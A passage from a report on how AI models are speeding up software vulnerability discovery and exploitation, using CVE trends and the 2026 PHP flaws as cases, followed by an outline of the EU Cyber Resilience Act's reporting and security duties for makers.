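Sunkavally, who had found the Langflow code-checker flaw in 2025, used Anthropic's Claude to find a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. VulnCheck reports that attackers later exploited it and that CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws. Publishing the flaw let owners repair their servers, but it also showed attackers where to look on servers that had not been repaired.

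Garrity also doubted Anthropic's figures. The company had reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, in which selected partners used its Mythos model to search for flaws. Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published CVEs, one of which attackers had exploited. The number may be low because many findings were minor or wrong, or because the software's makers had not finished fixing the flaws.

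The months since June favour the second explanation, at least in part. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* tracks the number of new CVEs each month.

| Month | New CVEs | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3,009 | 255 |
| April 2026 | 5,649 | 557 |
| June 2026 | 7,815 | 928 |
| August 2026 | 12,252 | 1,814 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 1,439 |

From July to November there were about 71,000 flaws, twice as many as in the first half of the year. Garrity's totals are therefore badly out of date as a measure of how much AI is finding. The exploitation rate may have changed, but if it had stayed at 1.4%, attackers would have started exploiting about 240 flaws in November, compared with about 80 a month in the first half.

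Attacks also appear to be increasing. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reported from Google's figures that exploitations had grown by almost 100%. VulnCheck had found growth of only 10% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The two organisations may count different things, so the gap does not prove that attacks accelerated over the summer.

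Google's figures also suggest that AI tends to find serious flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovered lead to remote code execution. This may be partly because researchers point their systems at important software and ask for important flaws, as Trend Micro says it does.

The clearest test so far came in October 2026 and concerned PHP, the programming language behind more than 70% of websites. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes two flaws that let strangers run code on a web server. A 2024 audit had pointed to one of them, but PHP's developers could not agree on a fix and did not know it could allow code execution. Researchers using AI tools showed that it could, and the security firm Calif reported both flaws on 11 August. OpenAI and the companies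 Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. That seems to be true, and it gave PHP's developers ten weeks to prepare. They lost some of the benefit at the end, when Calif published a video by mistake, rumours spread, and another company released the fix early, which let attackers study it. On 21 October, the day the official updates appeared, the security firm WatchTowr was already seeing attempts to exploit both flaws, according to *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). A week later, CISA had given federal agencies until that Thursday to act, and *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

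The case supports Garrity on discovery but also shows that finding flaws does little good unless they are fixed. If several teams found the same flaws within a few months, an attacker with a similar model could have found them too. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch, mostly because their versions are too old.

AI development tools may be in a worse position than PHP. A researcher told LeRobot's developers about the pickle flaw in December 2025, and seven months later it was still unclear whether they had released a fix. More AI-generated reports would not have helped them much. Advanced models probably help defenders more than attackers when a tool's maker has enough staff to fix flaws and its users install updates. But when a small team maintains a popular tool, finding flaws faster may mainly give attackers more of them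 to exploit.

### Duties on makers in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts some of the responsibility for security on the makers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Makers must also report severe incidents, which can include an intruder planting malicious code in the product, as happened to LiteLLM and Lightning.

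Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and fix new ones throughout a support period. A login that is off by default, as in Ray or older versions of Langflow, would then be hard to defend as a design choice, although Anyscale used that defence successfully in the CVE system.

The Act's rules for open-source software depend on how people make money from it. The Act does not cover volunteers who publish code without selling anything. A company that sells a product containing that code is responsible for the whole product, including the free parts, and must tell the project about any flaw it finds. The Act also has an intermediate category called open-source software stewards, such as foundations that support a project for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate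 with the authorities and report some exploited flaws, but the authorities cannot fine them.

This leaves uncertainty about many AI development tools, which companies give away while earning money from something related. NVIDIA does not charge for its simulator, Isaac Lab, but the software encourages people to buy the company's processors. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether that counts as commercial activity. A robot maker that ships an arm with LeRobot installed is a simpler case, because the arm is clearly for sale. The maker would have to deal with a flaw in LeRobot's policy server even if LeRobot's developers considered the code experimental.

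The reporting rules should make the public record of attacks more complete, though slowly, since the reports go to the authorities first. The rules apply only when a maker knows about an attack, so a company whose training library had silently altered its customers' checkpoints would not have to report it until the company found out.
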